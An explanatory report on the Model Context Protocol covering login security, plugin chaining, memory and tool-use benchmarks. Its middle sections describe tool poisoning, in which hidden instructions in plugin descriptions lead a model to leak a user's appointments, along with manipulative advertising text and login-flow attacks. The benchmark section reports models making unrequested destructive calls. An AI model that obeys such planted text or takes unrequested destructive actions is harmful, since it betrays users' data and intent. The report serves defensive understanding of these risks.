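The first column describes a well-built server. If the calendar company defines one scope that covers everything, its token is not much better than an API key with an expiry date. According to Model Context Protocol guidance, revoking an all-purpose token interrupts everything the client was doing, and a single broad scope makes auditing harder because it hides what the user meant each operation to do. The options in the other columns can be made safer than the table suggests. Some services offer narrow keys. A client can run command-line programs in a sandbox, with restricted access to files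 and the network, or ask the user before each risky command. The calendar company can't see or rely on these client-side limits.

Authorisation is optional in MCP, so the table does not simply compare MCP with its rivals. Under the specification, programs that use stdio, the transport for local servers, should skip the whole procedure above and take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings and secrets already available on the computer. In practice, these credentials are an API key or a borrowed login. A calendar plugin installed this way therefore uses MCP's message format without any of its login protections. A local server also runs with the same privileges as the client, a risk noted in MCP's security guidance.

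A person who works on their own computer with their own account may gain little from MCP's login rules, and a developer who already uses the calendar's command-line program would be right to find them a nuisance. The rules are much more useful when a client and a service have never dealt with each other, or when a company has to find out which program deleted a meeting. A model can't solve either problem by reading more carefully, but OAuth with a standard way to find the login and identify the client does. This is a strong argument for having some shared standard, but a weaker one for MCP's particular way of presenting tools, because Client ID Metadata Documents come from a general OAuth draft and a service could accept them while describing its operations in OpenAPI.

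### Descriptions that sell

A valid token shows that the calendar server has admitted the client, but not that the plugin can be trusted. The plugin's author writes the descriptions that the model reads, and MCP doesn't check them against what the code does. A description can be wrong by mistake or because the author meant to deceive, and the two raise different problems.

The mildest way a plugin description can mislead a model is by advertising. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models requests that one tool could satisfy, and offered both that tool and an identical copy with an edited description. They ran every request with the tools in both orders, because GPT-4.1 strongly preferred whichever came first. When they added a sentence to the copy's description claiming that the function was the most effective for its purpose and should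 be called whenever possible, GPT-4.1 used the copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. Combining several edits, including claims about active maintenance and 100,000 users, increased the ratio to about 12 to 1. Of the ten models tested, the most susceptible to the single added sentence was o4-mini, which is trained to reason before it answers, so extra reasoning did not obviously protect against the effect.

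The effect persists in newer models. Wang's *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. Each trial offered two tools, one of them described with uncheckable praise such as "world-class". Four kinds of praise together raised the praised tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A real specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped a tool about as much as a single superlative.

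When the tools are equally good, this harms rival developers. Wang also tested praise for tools that couldn't do the job. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however strong the praise. But when a tool's numerical limit was too low for the request, praise raised the share of trials in which nano chose it from 16% to 51%, and mini's share from 0% to 21%. Asked to handle a 300 MB file, nano chose a tool with a 5 MB limit in 80% of trials with praise and in half of trials without it, so part of the problem was arithmetic. Wang separated regions from numbers only after seeing the results, and both models are small. In a looser experiment with five models, all of them favored tools with sales-heavy descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 the least.

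Deleting the adjectives from tool descriptions would not remove every advantage. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP*, changed one part of a tool's presentation at a time and found that the arguments mattered more, and more consistently, than names or descriptions. They ran the experiments in August and September 2026 on five models, with reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. When models chose between two email tools, renaming one tool's `to` argument to `recipient_id` reduced its share of choices to between 1% and 10%. Renaming it `receiver` left the share close to 50%. Avoiding `recipient_id` may have been reasonable, since the name suggests an account number and the requests contained email addresses. When a request asked for a copy to go to a second person, and only one tool had a field for that, all five models picked that tool.

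These experiments suggest that presentation decides which tool a model picks when the tools look interchangeable. It matters much less when the request clearly rules one out, unless the reason is a numeric limit. A dishonest author can therefore easily attract traffic to a tool, and may sometimes, with more difficulty, attract requests the tool can't handle.

### Descriptions that give orders

A hostile description can contain instructions as well as praise. The to-do list plugin's description could include an instruction to copy the user's appointments somewhere they don't belong, and the model might follow it though the user never asked for this. The security company Invariant Labs named this attack "tool poisoning". *MCPThreatHive* (2026) notes that attackers can hide such text in characters that a human reviewer doesn't see.

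The broadest test of poisoned plugin descriptions is MCPTox, a benchmark of 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real MCP servers. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) summarises the results: the 20 mainstream agent setups generally failed, and more capable models were often easier to exploit. This may be because a poisoned description is an instruction, and stronger models are better at following instructions. Newer models may resist more of these attacks, but the trend within MCPTox gives no reason to assume so.

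Reviewing a plugin before installing it helps only while the plugin stays the same. MCP doesn't tie a description to a fixed version, so a server can pass an audit and later behave quite differently, as *MCPThreatHive* points out. Tool lists are meant to change, and clients routinely fetch them again. A client could store the descriptions the user approved and ask again when one changes, but this is optional. Plugins that behave exactly as described can also cause harm. For example, a weather tool might return text that an attacker has tampered with, and a second tool might then write it to disk.

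Warning models about the advertising has done little to counter it. Wang told five models that some tools came from commercial partners, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its choices noticeably. A "Sponsored" label on the tool worked better, reducing the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of the five. For the unsuitable tools, listing limits in separate fields and removing the sales text raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%. Wang therefore wants registries, the directories where clients find plugins, to present limits as fields, keep sales text away from the model and shuffle the order. This would do less against tool poisoning, since an attacker can also lie in a field. Faghih and colleagues would rather give models a trusted third party's records of how a tool has behaved for others. *Weighing the Envelope* also describes a proposal to generate descriptions from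 a tool's code, which is attractive when the code is available, but users of a remote service usually don't have it.

Narrow permissions still help when all of this fails. If the token only covers `events:read`, no description can trick the assistant into deleting an appointment with it. A description could still trick the assistant into reading her appointments and sending them elsewhere with another tool.

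### Shared checks and shared flaws

Without the protocol, a model reading ordinary web documentation could still encounter the same exaggerated claims and hidden instructions, and there would be fewer convenient places to deal with them. Every MCP tool has its description in the same field, so one piece of software can inspect them all. Anthropic's directory lists over 950 servers and serves millions of people a day, so a rule enforced there would have a wide effect. A shared protocol also makes login flaws easier to fix. Lauber's proposal came with working code for the official Go and TypeScript libraries, and developers who use those libraries get the comparison without writing it, though some must first change their own software to pass `iss` along. A hundred hand-written connectors would each have to be fixed separately, mostly by people who don't know what a mix-up attack is.

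Attackers like a shared component for the same reason. A flaw in the widely used component mcp-remote (CVE-2025-6514) let a malicious server run commands on the computer of someone who connected to it. The security researcher who publishes as felixbillieres showed that a malicious server could also steal credentials by combining a genuine company's login page with its own addresses in the login documents that clients fetch. The researcher reported that Anthropic had confirmed the attack was viable. The 2026 issuer check should stop it, provided the genuine company sends `iss`.

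The two cases call for different precautions. The mcp-remote flaw was a bug in one piece of code, so a developer who had written a separate implementation of MCP was safe from it. Separate implementations help against such bugs, and a protocol allows them because only the messages have to match. Mix-ups come from the rules themselves, so a developer who followed the earlier rules perfectly in original code could still be exposed.

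A server that connects many clients to an outside service can also become a shared weakness. Suppose a company runs a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that connects to a calendar service, and the calendar service identifies that server by a single ID. A user approves the server once, and her browser stores a record of the approval. An attacker then registers a new client with the MCP server and sends her a link. When she opens it, the calendar service matches the ID to her earlier approval and skips the consent page, and the attacker gets the access. Security specialists call this a confused deputy. The MCP guidance requires such servers to ask the user for separate consent for each client before they contact the outside service.

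This evidence favors shared rules for login, because the mistakes are subtle and few developers would find them on their own. But shared rules are slow to fix. Specialists described the mix-up in 2016, yet MCP didn't require clients to check for it until July 2026, and server support for the check is still optional.

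## How do memory and intermediate results pass from one plugin to the next?

People use "memory" for three different things. One is state inside a task, such as the books already in a customer's basket. Another is a result that one plugin produces and another needs, such as an invoice total that goes into an expense claim. The third is long-term knowledge about a user, such as a note from months ago that her employer pays expenses in euros. A shared standard helps much more with some of these than with others.

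### A basket with a name

MCP no longer has sessions, so a server that keeps a basket between calls has to give the basket an identifier. In the bookshop it might look like this, with each result after the arrow:

```text
create_basket()                              -> basket_id: "bsk_q7m2x9"
add_item(basket_id="bsk_q7m2x9",
         isbn="9780140449136")               -> 1 item in basket
checkout(basket_id="bsk_q7m2x9")             -> order: "5521"
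```

The basket stays on the shop's server. The model has only its identifier, known as an explicit handle, and copies it into each later call. Alexander, whose proposal removed sessions, stresses that MCP has no special message or data type for handles. In the protocol, `basket_id` is an ordinary string that appears in one result and then in the next call's arguments. GitHub's server already worked this way with pull request numbers, and Stripe's with customer IDs.

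Alexander's main argument for handles is that a session allows exactly one of everything. When an agent sends several subagents to look for products, for example, they should all fill the same basket, but each needs its own browser because they visit different sites at the same time. If they share a session, they disrupt each other's browsing, but separate sessions give them separate baskets. With handles, the main agent creates one basket and gives its ID to every subagent, and each opens its own browser. Handles also appear in the text of the conversation, so a client that saves conversations saves them too, and the user can return to her basket the next day on another device. Hardly any clients could do this with sessions, because they couldn't resume them. In the Model Context Protocol release-candidate post, MCP's maintainers add that a model can reason about handles and combine them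 across tools, which it couldn't do with state hidden in the transport. They report this from experience and give no measurements.

Handles can fail in ways that sessions don't. The model may write an ID slightly wrong. In a long conversation, the client may summarise the older part to save room and drop the ID, so the model can no longer find the basket. Alexander replies that such a summary would also omit what was in a session's basket. This only partly answers the objection, because with a session the next `checkout` call would still reach the right basket. A server can reduce the damage by offering a tool that lists the user's baskets.

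Handles also end up in chat logs and in prompts for other agents, so the server should check on every call that the basket belongs to the person asking. Without a login, the ID is the only protection, and Alexander recommends at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime. The tool's description should include the lifetime so that the model can see it. An error that identifies the basket as expired lets the model start a new one, whereas "invalid argument" tends to lead to pointless retries.

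A model can manage all this without a standard. In ordinary tool use, a service can return an ID and accept it in a later call, and this would also work with a service described in OpenAPI. But the ID only works on the server that issued it. A courier's plugin can't read the bookshop's basket, so it has to receive any information it needs as data.

### One expense claim, three ways

Suppose a user asks her assistant to file last month's Hotel Aurora invoice as an expense. Her mailbox plugin finds an invoice for 500 dollars, a currency plugin converts the amount to 450 euros at that day's rate, and an expenses plugin files the claim. A different company runs each plugin.

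The model can make each call itself. It calls `find_invoice`, reads the result, copies the 500 dollars and the date into a call to `convert`, and then copies the 450 euros into `create_expense`. The three companies don't have to agree on anything. If one plugin has a field named `total` and another has one named `amount`, the model matches them. If the mailbox contains two invoices from the same hotel, the model can compare them or ask the user.

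The drawback is that every result goes into the context, and the client has to run the model again after each call. This hardly matters for three short results. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes a worse case, in which a user wants the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting copied from Google Drive into a customer record. The model has to read the whole transcript and write it out again, which could add 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process, not the access tokens used for logins). The model may also make mistakes while copying.

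The model can instead write a program that makes the calls. The client presents the tools as functions, runs the program in a sandbox, and returns only what the program prints.

```python
invoice = await find_invoice(query="Hotel Aurora, November")
euros = await convert(amount=invoice["total"],
                      source=invoice["currency"], target="EUR",
                      date=invoice["date"])
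expense = await create_expense(amount=euros["amount"], currency="EUR",
                               receipt=invoice["id"])
print(expense["id"])
```

Now the 500-dollar figure goes directly from one plugin to the next, and the rest of the invoice never enters the context. This helps privacy as well as reducing cost. Anthropic also describes a client that replaces names and email addresses with placeholders before they reach the model, then restores the real values when the program passes them to another tool.

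### What the program has to know in advance

When the model wrote `invoice["total"]`, it hadn't seen an invoice. With direct calls it can look at each result before deciding what to do with it, but a program has to name the fields beforehand. An output schema supplies those names. The one for `find_invoice` might contain:

```json
"outputSchema": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "id":       {"type": "string"},
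    "total":    {"type": "number", "description": "Including tax"},
    "currency": {"type": "string", "description": "Three letters, e.g. USD"},
    "date":     {"type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD"}
  },
  "required": ["id", "total", "currency", "date"]
}
```

Output schemas are optional in MCP, and a tool author who omits them may not notice any harm while models call the tools directly. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) tested models writing programs with and without this information. Rai built 42 mock tools on 12 servers and gave three open models 119 tasks, with reasoning turned off. In one condition, each function came with a handwritten note on what it returned. In the other, the model was told only that the result would be a list or a set of named values.

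| Model | Direct calls | Program, with notes | Program, without notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

For Gemma and Nemotron, programs were better than direct calls with the notes and much worse without them. The notes made little difference for Qwen. Rai allowed up to three programs per task, so a capable model could use one to print a result and look at it, but it is unclear whether Qwen did. Rai wrote the notes, and they were probably better than many developers would write, so the experiment shows the value of the information but isn't evidence that MCP's format for it is better than OpenAPI's.

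An output schema can specify that `total` is a number, but not whether it is in cents or excludes tax, unless the author adds a description like the one above. The schema also doesn't link one plugin's field to another's. Alexander notes that even within a single server, nothing declares that the `basket_id` from one tool belongs in another, and suggests shared definitions as a possible future addition.

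### Do programs save as much as developers report?

Programs often come with a search function that loads only the schemas a task needs. Loading fewer schemas accounts for Anthropic's reduction from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, and for the reduction from 1.17 million to about 1,000 that Carey's *Code Mode* reports for Cloudflare's API. Neither figure measures how many tokens chaining saves.

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that calling tools from code reduced average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on an internal search test rose from 25.6% to 28.5%. Its example of a suitable job is checking which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budgets. With direct calls, over 2,000 lines of expenses enter the context and the model has to add them up. When the tools are called from code, the program does the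 sums and returns two or three names.

Rai's tests allow a cleaner comparison. In two conditions, a small model first chose a few suitable tools, so the large model didn't have to read all 42 schemas whether it used programs or direct calls. Programs used 62% fewer tokens than direct calls with Qwen and Gemma, and 72% fewer with Nemotron. All three models also solved more tasks with programs.

With stronger models and more realistic office work, token savings vary a lot. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in a simulated software company. Programs cut Opus's token use from 945,000 to 406,000 per task and raised its score from 44.9% to 52.9%. With programs, GPT-5.5 used about half as many tokens and scored the same. On professional tasks from banking, consulting and law, programs cut token use by only 15% for Opus and 22% for GPT-5.5,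 and both models scored slightly lower.

In a larger comparison, *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models and found that 11 did at least as well with code as with direct calls. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini did 20 to 27 points worse with code, mostly because they wrote line breaks in a form that Python rejects. The test provides limited evidence about chaining, however, because its functions only returned their own arguments. When a model needed the result of one call for the next, such as an exchange rate, it had to work out that result from its own knowledge. The test does show that models can write long series of calls. Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave out direct calls when a task required about 70 at once, but it still made all 100 when it used a program.

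### Errors and approvals

In Mak and colleagues' simulated company, 93.3% of direct tool calls succeeded, but only 65.2% of programs did. A typical program contained two tool calls, so about 87% of programs should have succeeded if each call were as reliable as a direct one. Programs therefore seem to introduce additional failures. Judging by the scores, the models usually recovered, at least when they could safely try again.

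Rerunning a program is riskier when it files an expense. Suppose the last line of the program above uses the wrong field name, and the correct one is `expense_id`. The program files the claim and then stops with an error. The model corrects the name and runs everything again, so the user claims for her hotel twice. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, a developer guide, therefore recommends tools that are safe to repeat. The expenses plugin could, for instance, recognise a repeated receipt and return the existing claim.

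OpenAI also recommends direct calls by default for anything that changes data or needs approval. For each tool, the developer can allow direct calls by the model, calls from a program, or both. In the expense task, a program could find the invoice and convert the amount, and the model could then call `create_expense` itself. The user would see "450 euros, Hotel Aurora" before she agreed to anything. OpenAI's client can also pause a running program until she approves an MCP call. Approving the whole program beforehand would be a much weaker check, because nobody would know the amount yet.

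### Declaring the steps beforehand

Someone can also write the steps down before any user asks. The OpenAPI Initiative, which maintains OpenAPI, published a format for this called Arazzo in 2024. An Arazzo file lists steps, each of which refers to an operation in an OpenAPI file, and specifies where each value comes from. The expense task would look roughly like this, with some of the arguments left out:

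```yaml
workflowId: file-invoice
steps:
  - stepId: find
    operationId: $sourceDescriptions.mail.findInvoice
    parameters:
      - {name: query, in: query, value: $inputs.query}
    successCriteria:
      - condition: $statusCode == 200
    outputs:
      id: $response.body#/id
      total: $response.body#/total
  - stepId: convert
    operationId: $sourceDescriptions.rates.convert
    parameters:
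      - {name: amount, in: query, value: $steps.find.outputs.total}
    outputs:
      amount: $response.body#/amount
    onFailure:
      - {name: again, type: retry, retryAfter: 2, retryLimit: 3}
  - stepId: file
    operationId: $sourceDescriptions.expenses.createExpense
    requestBody:
      payload:
        amount: $steps.convert.outputs.amount
        receipt: $steps.find.outputs.id
```

The model only chooses this workflow and supplies the search words, and ordinary software does the rest. If the currency service fails, the software retries up to three times, two seconds apart. An accountant can review the file once and know that every claim will follow the same steps. But the workflow can handle a search that finds two invoices only if its author planned for that case. Arazzo 1.0 also has no step for asking a person a question, so approval has to come before the workflow or between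 two shorter ones. A developer could get around this by offering the whole workflow as one MCP tool, whose server can send the user a question partway through.

| | Model makes each call | Model writes a program | Declared workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Every result, plus a new run of the model after each call | The program and what it prints | The choice of workflow, its inputs and its final output |
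| Errors | The model reads each one and can change its plan | The program handles those the model foresaw, and may stop halfway on others | The author's rules for retrying or stopping apply |
| Approval | Before any call | Wherever the client pauses the program | Before or after the workflow |
| Needed in advance | Descriptions of arguments | Descriptions of arguments and results, and a sandbox | The workflow, and software to run it |

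None of the experiments above included a declared workflow, so the last column is inferred from how the format works. A declared workflow probably suits tasks that a company repeats thousands of times, but for a one-off request, writing the file would take longer than doing the task.

Anthropic suggests an approach in between, where the model saves a program that worked and reuses it later, perhaps as part of an Agent Skill. Mak and colleagues tried a version of this by giving models a shell and a folder for their own tools. Opus wrote 21 tools in the simulated company and used 12 of them in later tasks, but neither model scored detectably better than when it wrote new commands each time.

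A model can chain plugins without a shared format for chaining. Anthropic has published examples in Python and TypeScript, and OpenAI's system runs JavaScript, but the difference in languages causes little trouble because the model writes a new program for each task. Models, especially weaker ones, do need to know what the tools return.

### Jobs that take an hour

Suppose the expenses service takes an hour to check a receipt. Many clients and networks would close the connection long before it finished. A common workaround was to split the tool into one that starts the job and returns an ID, and another that reports whether the job has finished. The model then has to call the second tool repeatedly until the job is done.

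*Tasks* (Bansal and Chang, 2025) collects cases from Amazon where this went badly. One team's model invented job names if it hadn't listed the real ones first. With a research tool, the model sometimes checked once for results, told the user it was "waiting", and ended its turn. Nothing further happened until the user wrote again, because a model does nothing between runs.

Their proposal gave this work to the client. It entered MCP as an experiment in November 2025 and is now an optional extension. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server can answer a `tools/call` request with a task ID, a status and a suggested interval between checks. The client then sends `tasks/get` at that interval until the status is completed, failed or cancelled. If the service needs the user's project code halfway through, the status changes to `input_required`, and the client asks the user for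 it and sends the answer with `tasks/update`. The client should store the ID so that it can pick up the job again after a crash. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks Extension*, the client can do all this without showing the model and pass on only the final result, so the model receives the result of an hour-long job just as it would for any other call.

The 2025 version was harder to use. Clients had to fetch the tool list to find out which tools could run as tasks, and questions to the user still needed an open connection. Now the server decides whether to run each request as a task, provided the client has declared support. Cancellation is still weak because the server has to acknowledge a request to cancel but may finish the job anyway, so a user who cancels an expense claim should check whether it went through.

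A standard helps most with this part of chaining, because a model can't restart itself to check on a job, however well it reads. Without a standard, a client could offer a background timer that runs the model again every ten minutes, which would work with any service's job IDs. But every check would need a model run, and the model would have to handle each service's jobs correctly.

### What an assistant keeps about its user

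The program for the expense claim contained "EUR", although the user never mentioned euros. The assistant could have taken the currency from a stored note about her employer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all keep such notes, and each product's developer decides for itself what to store, how to organise it and when to show it to the model.

As of late 2026, none of the standards in this comparison (MCP, OpenAPI, Arazzo and Agent Skills) has a format for the notes an assistant keeps about a person. MCP can standardise access to those notes. The MCP project publishes a sample memory server that stores facts about people and things in a file on the user's computer, and any MCP client can connect to it. But the file's layout is specific to that server, and connecting to it doesn't export the memory a client already has.

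Users mostly move memories between assistants by copying text. Anthropic and Google both offer a way to import memories, in which the user pastes a prepared request into her old assistant to list what it has stored about her, then pastes the answer into the new one. European data protection law gives people the right to receive, in a machine-readable form, the personal data they have provided, but it doesn't prescribe a common format and may not cover an assistant's own inferences about a user.

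Copying is crude but works surprisingly well, because the receiving model can read any reasonable list without a schema, including a line like "Employer pays expenses in euros". The user can also read the list and delete what she doesn't want to pass on. She should review it anyway, since a false or malicious line could affect every later conversation. Because a model writes the list, it may leave things out or make them up. It may also omit when or where the old assistant learned something, so that a two-year-old note about her employer looks the same as yesterday's.

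A model can largely do without a standard when copying notes from one assistant to another once, but keeping their notes in sync takes more coordination. If the user changes jobs and corrects only one assistant, the other still has the old employer, and deleting a note from one leaves the copy in the other. To fix this, each note would need an identifier and dates, and the companies would have to agree to pass on changes and deletions.

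## Can a model use an unfamiliar plugin from its description alone?

The best current models can mostly use an unfamiliar plugin from its description alone, if the description is an ordinary tool schema and there are only a few dozen tools to choose from. This was much less clear in 2023, when two well-known projects, Gorilla and ToolLLM, each fine-tuned an open model on a large collection of tools. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) reports 1,645 tools in Gorilla's collection and 16,464 in ToolLLM's.

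The usual alternative to fine-tuning was to put worked examples in the prompt. In *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models* (2023), Hsieh and colleagues replaced the examples with documentation. On existing tests, models did about as well with documentation alone as with examples. On a new test with hundreds of tools, they did much better with documentation alone than with examples alone. Documentation can describe every tool, even when there are too many to cover with a handful of examples.

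### Tasks on real servers

Newer tests also require the model to find the right tools and combine them. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) uses 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools, including servers for GitHub, Slack and Notion. Human experts wrote the 1,000 tasks, and no request names a server, a tool or an argument. For each task, the model receives about 15 tool schemas and needs about four of them, while the rest are plausible distractors. Nearly every task needs tools from at least two servers.

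In a sample task published by Scale AI, which runs the test's leaderboard, the user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on advertising controls, and for the date and locality of their company's most engaging campaign between 2015 and 2023. The model has to find the paper in a research archive and the campaigns in a Notion database, then identify the three campaigns that tie for first place. GLM 4.5 found the paper but searched for the campaigns in a data store about construction companies, and gave up. GPT-5 found the Notion database and reported all three campaigns.

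Each task has a list of facts that a correct answer must contain, about five on average. A second language model scores each fact 1, 0.5 or 0, and the task counts as a pass if the average is at least 0.75. Only the final answer counts, so a model can take any route to it. GLM 4.5 scored 0.4.

As of October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 has the highest score, 88.1%, but Claude Fable 5.1 is effectively level at 87.2%, since each figure has a margin of error of about two points. Scale AI reported 44.5% for GPT-5 when it launched the test, but the rules have since become more generous. In April 2026 the company changed the judge, added retries for temporary errors and replaced a limit of 20 turns with one of 100 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.3% under the old rules and 69.8% under the new ones.

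Most of these plugins are only somewhat unfamiliar. GitHub and Slack published documentation long before MCP existed, and the models very probably saw it in training. Half the tasks are also public, with their answers. Bandi and colleagues kept the other half private and found that 19 of 20 models did better on the public half, by up to 9.6 points. They regard this gap as only a reason to investigate, since the public tasks may be easier for some models. The private half is a reasonable check for memorised tasks, but not for memorised tools, because both halves use the same servers.

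Rai's experiment is better evidence on that point because it used mock tools written for the study. The models can't have trained on these tools, although the tools may resemble real ones. Two of the three models still solved over 85% of the tasks with direct calls.

### Conversations with simulated services

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is older and more widely used than MCP-Atlas. In its simplest tasks, the model reads a request and some function descriptions, then writes a call. A program compares the structure of that call with the expected answer. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that leading models already excelled at single-turn calls but still struggled with memory, long tasks and decisions that depend on earlier results.

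BFCL's harder tasks are conversations of several turns in which the model uses simulated services, such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. The tasks use 128 functions in all. Each of the 200 conversations has four versions: a plain one, one where a necessary function is missing at first, one where the user leaves out a necessary detail, and one with a much longer context. After every turn, a program checks whether the service is in the right state and whether the model has obtained the expected results.

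Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) ran these conversations on 13 models in *CAREFUL-Bench*. Here are four of the models, with the percentage of conversations each passed.

| Model | Plain | Function missing | Detail missing | Long context | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0 | 72.0 | 64.5 | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5 | 66.5 | 55.5 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0 | 49.5 | 42.5 | 46.5 | 49.1 |
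| Qwen3-8B | 52.0 | 46.5 | 35.5 | 31.5 | 41.4 |

The 70.1% is the best score in Kovalenko and Redchych's study, and larger models may well do better. Their $100 budget for commercial models ruled out Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

It is odd that a small open model trained for function calling beats Claude Sonnet 5.5. One possible reason is practice, since BFCL's functions, conversations and reference answers are all public and a developer can train on them or on close imitations. Another is the scoring, which ignores extra calls as long as the service ends up in the right state. When Kovalenko and Redchych also failed every conversation with an unrequested destructive call or a duplicated change, the order reversed, with 59.1% for Sonnet and 53.6% for Llama-xLAM-2-8B. ("Destructive" here includes deleting files, sending messages and spending money.)

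### Where the calls go wrong

A strong model given 15 tool schemas seldom fails because it picks the wrong tool. Bandi and colleagues used an automated diagnosis to assign one main cause to each of about 6,900 failures on MCP-Atlas, and 9.0% were due to choosing the wrong tool. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 209 of the 1,000 tasks, but only 1.7% of those failures, or about four, had this cause. Weaker or older models sometimes fail earlier, by not using tools at all. For example, OpenAI's o3 Pro made no tool calls in 40.1% of its failed tasks.

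Most failures (63.3%) had little to do with calling tools. The model misunderstood the task, stopped too soon, misread a result, or made a similar mistake. GPT-5.4 stopped too soon in 41.4% of its failures, compared with 3.6% for GPT-5.5, which more often drew a wrong conclusion from what it had found.

**Filling in arguments.** Malformed arguments caused 6.9% of all the failures and 11.8% of those by Opus 4.7, or about 25 tasks. GPT-5.5 also had more trouble with arguments than with choosing tools, while GPT-5.4 had more trouble choosing tools. The BFCL results suggest a related weakness, since a missing detail lowered the score of every model in the table above more than a missing function did. The model should ask the user for a missing detail, because guessing can produce a valid call with the wrong contents.

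**Ordering calls.** Neither test directly scores whether a model makes calls in the right order. BFCL's software contains a check on order, but its developers have disabled it. Order still matters when one call needs an ID that another returns, so mistakes show up as failed calls. In the 200 plain conversations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 86 failed calls. It also made 459 more read-only calls than the 532 in the reference solutions. It seems to work out what to do partly by exploring and recovering from errors. This is fine for listing the files in a folder, but not for calling `create_order`, which charges the customer's card.

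Small models can recognise fairly well that no tool fits a task when that is the only thing they have to decide. The base model in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) recognised irrelevant tools in 88.8% of one set of BFCL's single-turn tasks and 81.1% of another. Small models do far worse in longer conversations. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model passed 11.7% of the conversations with a missing function, and a small Gemma model passed none. But they passed only 30.0% and 17.2% of the ordinary conversations, so the missing function explains only part of the failure.

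When a function is missing, models often call a different one. In the bookshop, a user might ask to reserve a book when there is no reservation tool, and the model might buy it instead. In the conversations with a missing function, Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 104 destructive calls that nobody had asked for. Its score falls from 72% to 50% if conversations with such calls count as failures.

### Large catalogues and near-duplicates

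MCP-Atlas never offers more than 37 tools at once, but a client connected to a dozen plugins may have hundreds. Rai gave a Qwen model the schemas of 42, 200 and 2,000 tools, with ten tasks at each size. The model solved nine tasks with 42 tools and nine with 200. With 2,000, the schemas no longer fitted into its context and it solved none. Ten tasks are too few to reveal a modest decline between 42 and 200.

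*EarthVerse* (2026), a test of scientific work on natural hazards, did find a decline. The score was 9.8 points lower with a catalogue of 170 tools than with a basic set of six, which included a tool for running Python. The score did not fall steadily as the catalogue grew, so the number of tools can't be the whole explanation. According to *EarthVerse*, the additional tools offered similar analyses based on different assumptions, such as about units, and the model sometimes combined their results as if they were comparable.

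Near-duplicate tools probably reduce accuracy more than the number of tools does. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) expanded a library from 100 to 500 tools and found that accuracy sometimes fell. It attributes this to tools with very similar descriptions, such as two versions of a thermodynamic calculator, because a search can return the wrong one, or return both and leave the model to choose based on a subtle difference. If so, adding 100 weather tools should hardly affect whether a model finds `create_order`, while adding a second bookshop might. Earlier research cited in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) found that accuracy falls both when catalogues grow and when they gain similar tools.

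The usual remedy is to search the catalogue first and give the model only a few candidates. *TRACER* (2026) tested this with 128 tools. Three of the four models chose more accurately from five candidates than from the full list (GPT-5.4 improved by 4.7 points), and the fourth did about equally well with either. On a set of banking tasks, however, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 did better with the full list. Searching first helps only if the search returns the right tool.

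Finding the right tools gets harder as catalogues grow. In Rai's experiment, the search step found 65% of the needed tools in a catalogue of 200 and 44% in a catalogue of 2,000. Letting the model go back to the whole catalogue after a failed attempt raised its success rate to 90% at both sizes. *ToolSearcher* (2026) tested several search methods with a small Qwen model, and all of them got worse as the library grew from 4,000 to 8,000 and then 16,000 tools.

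Misses also compound when a task needs several tools. A typical MCP-Atlas task needs four. If a search finds each one 90% of the time, and the misses are independent, it finds all four only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

### Faults in 10,831 servers

Tests of tool use tend to have better descriptions than a user would find by picking plugins at random. Zhang and Zhu, for example, collected 49,937 web services for their test and kept 3,571, after removing those that didn't respond reliably or had problems they couldn't repair. They put the remaining documentation into one format and filled gaps by calling the services to see what they returned. MCP-Atlas uses servers as they are, but many of them belong to well-known products.

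Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, studied the tool descriptions that developers publish. They collected 10,831 MCP servers from GitHub and four directories in March 2025, four months after MCP's release, and extracted the tool descriptions and the code behind them. GPT-4o-mini compared the two, listed the problems and sorted them into categories. The researchers then matched the categories to established standards for software documentation and ended up with 18 types of fault in four groups.

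| Group | Fault | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Wrong meaning for an argument | 3,449 |
| | Unclear limits on what the tool can do | 1,137 |
| | Behaviour that the description omits | 931 |
| | Behaviour that the tool doesn't have | 572 |
| | Wrong type for an argument | 203 |
| | Inconsistent behaviour | 72 |
| Functionality | Repeated tool name | 7,894 |
| | Confusing account of what the tool does | 3,572 |
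| | No indication of when to use it | 2,972 |
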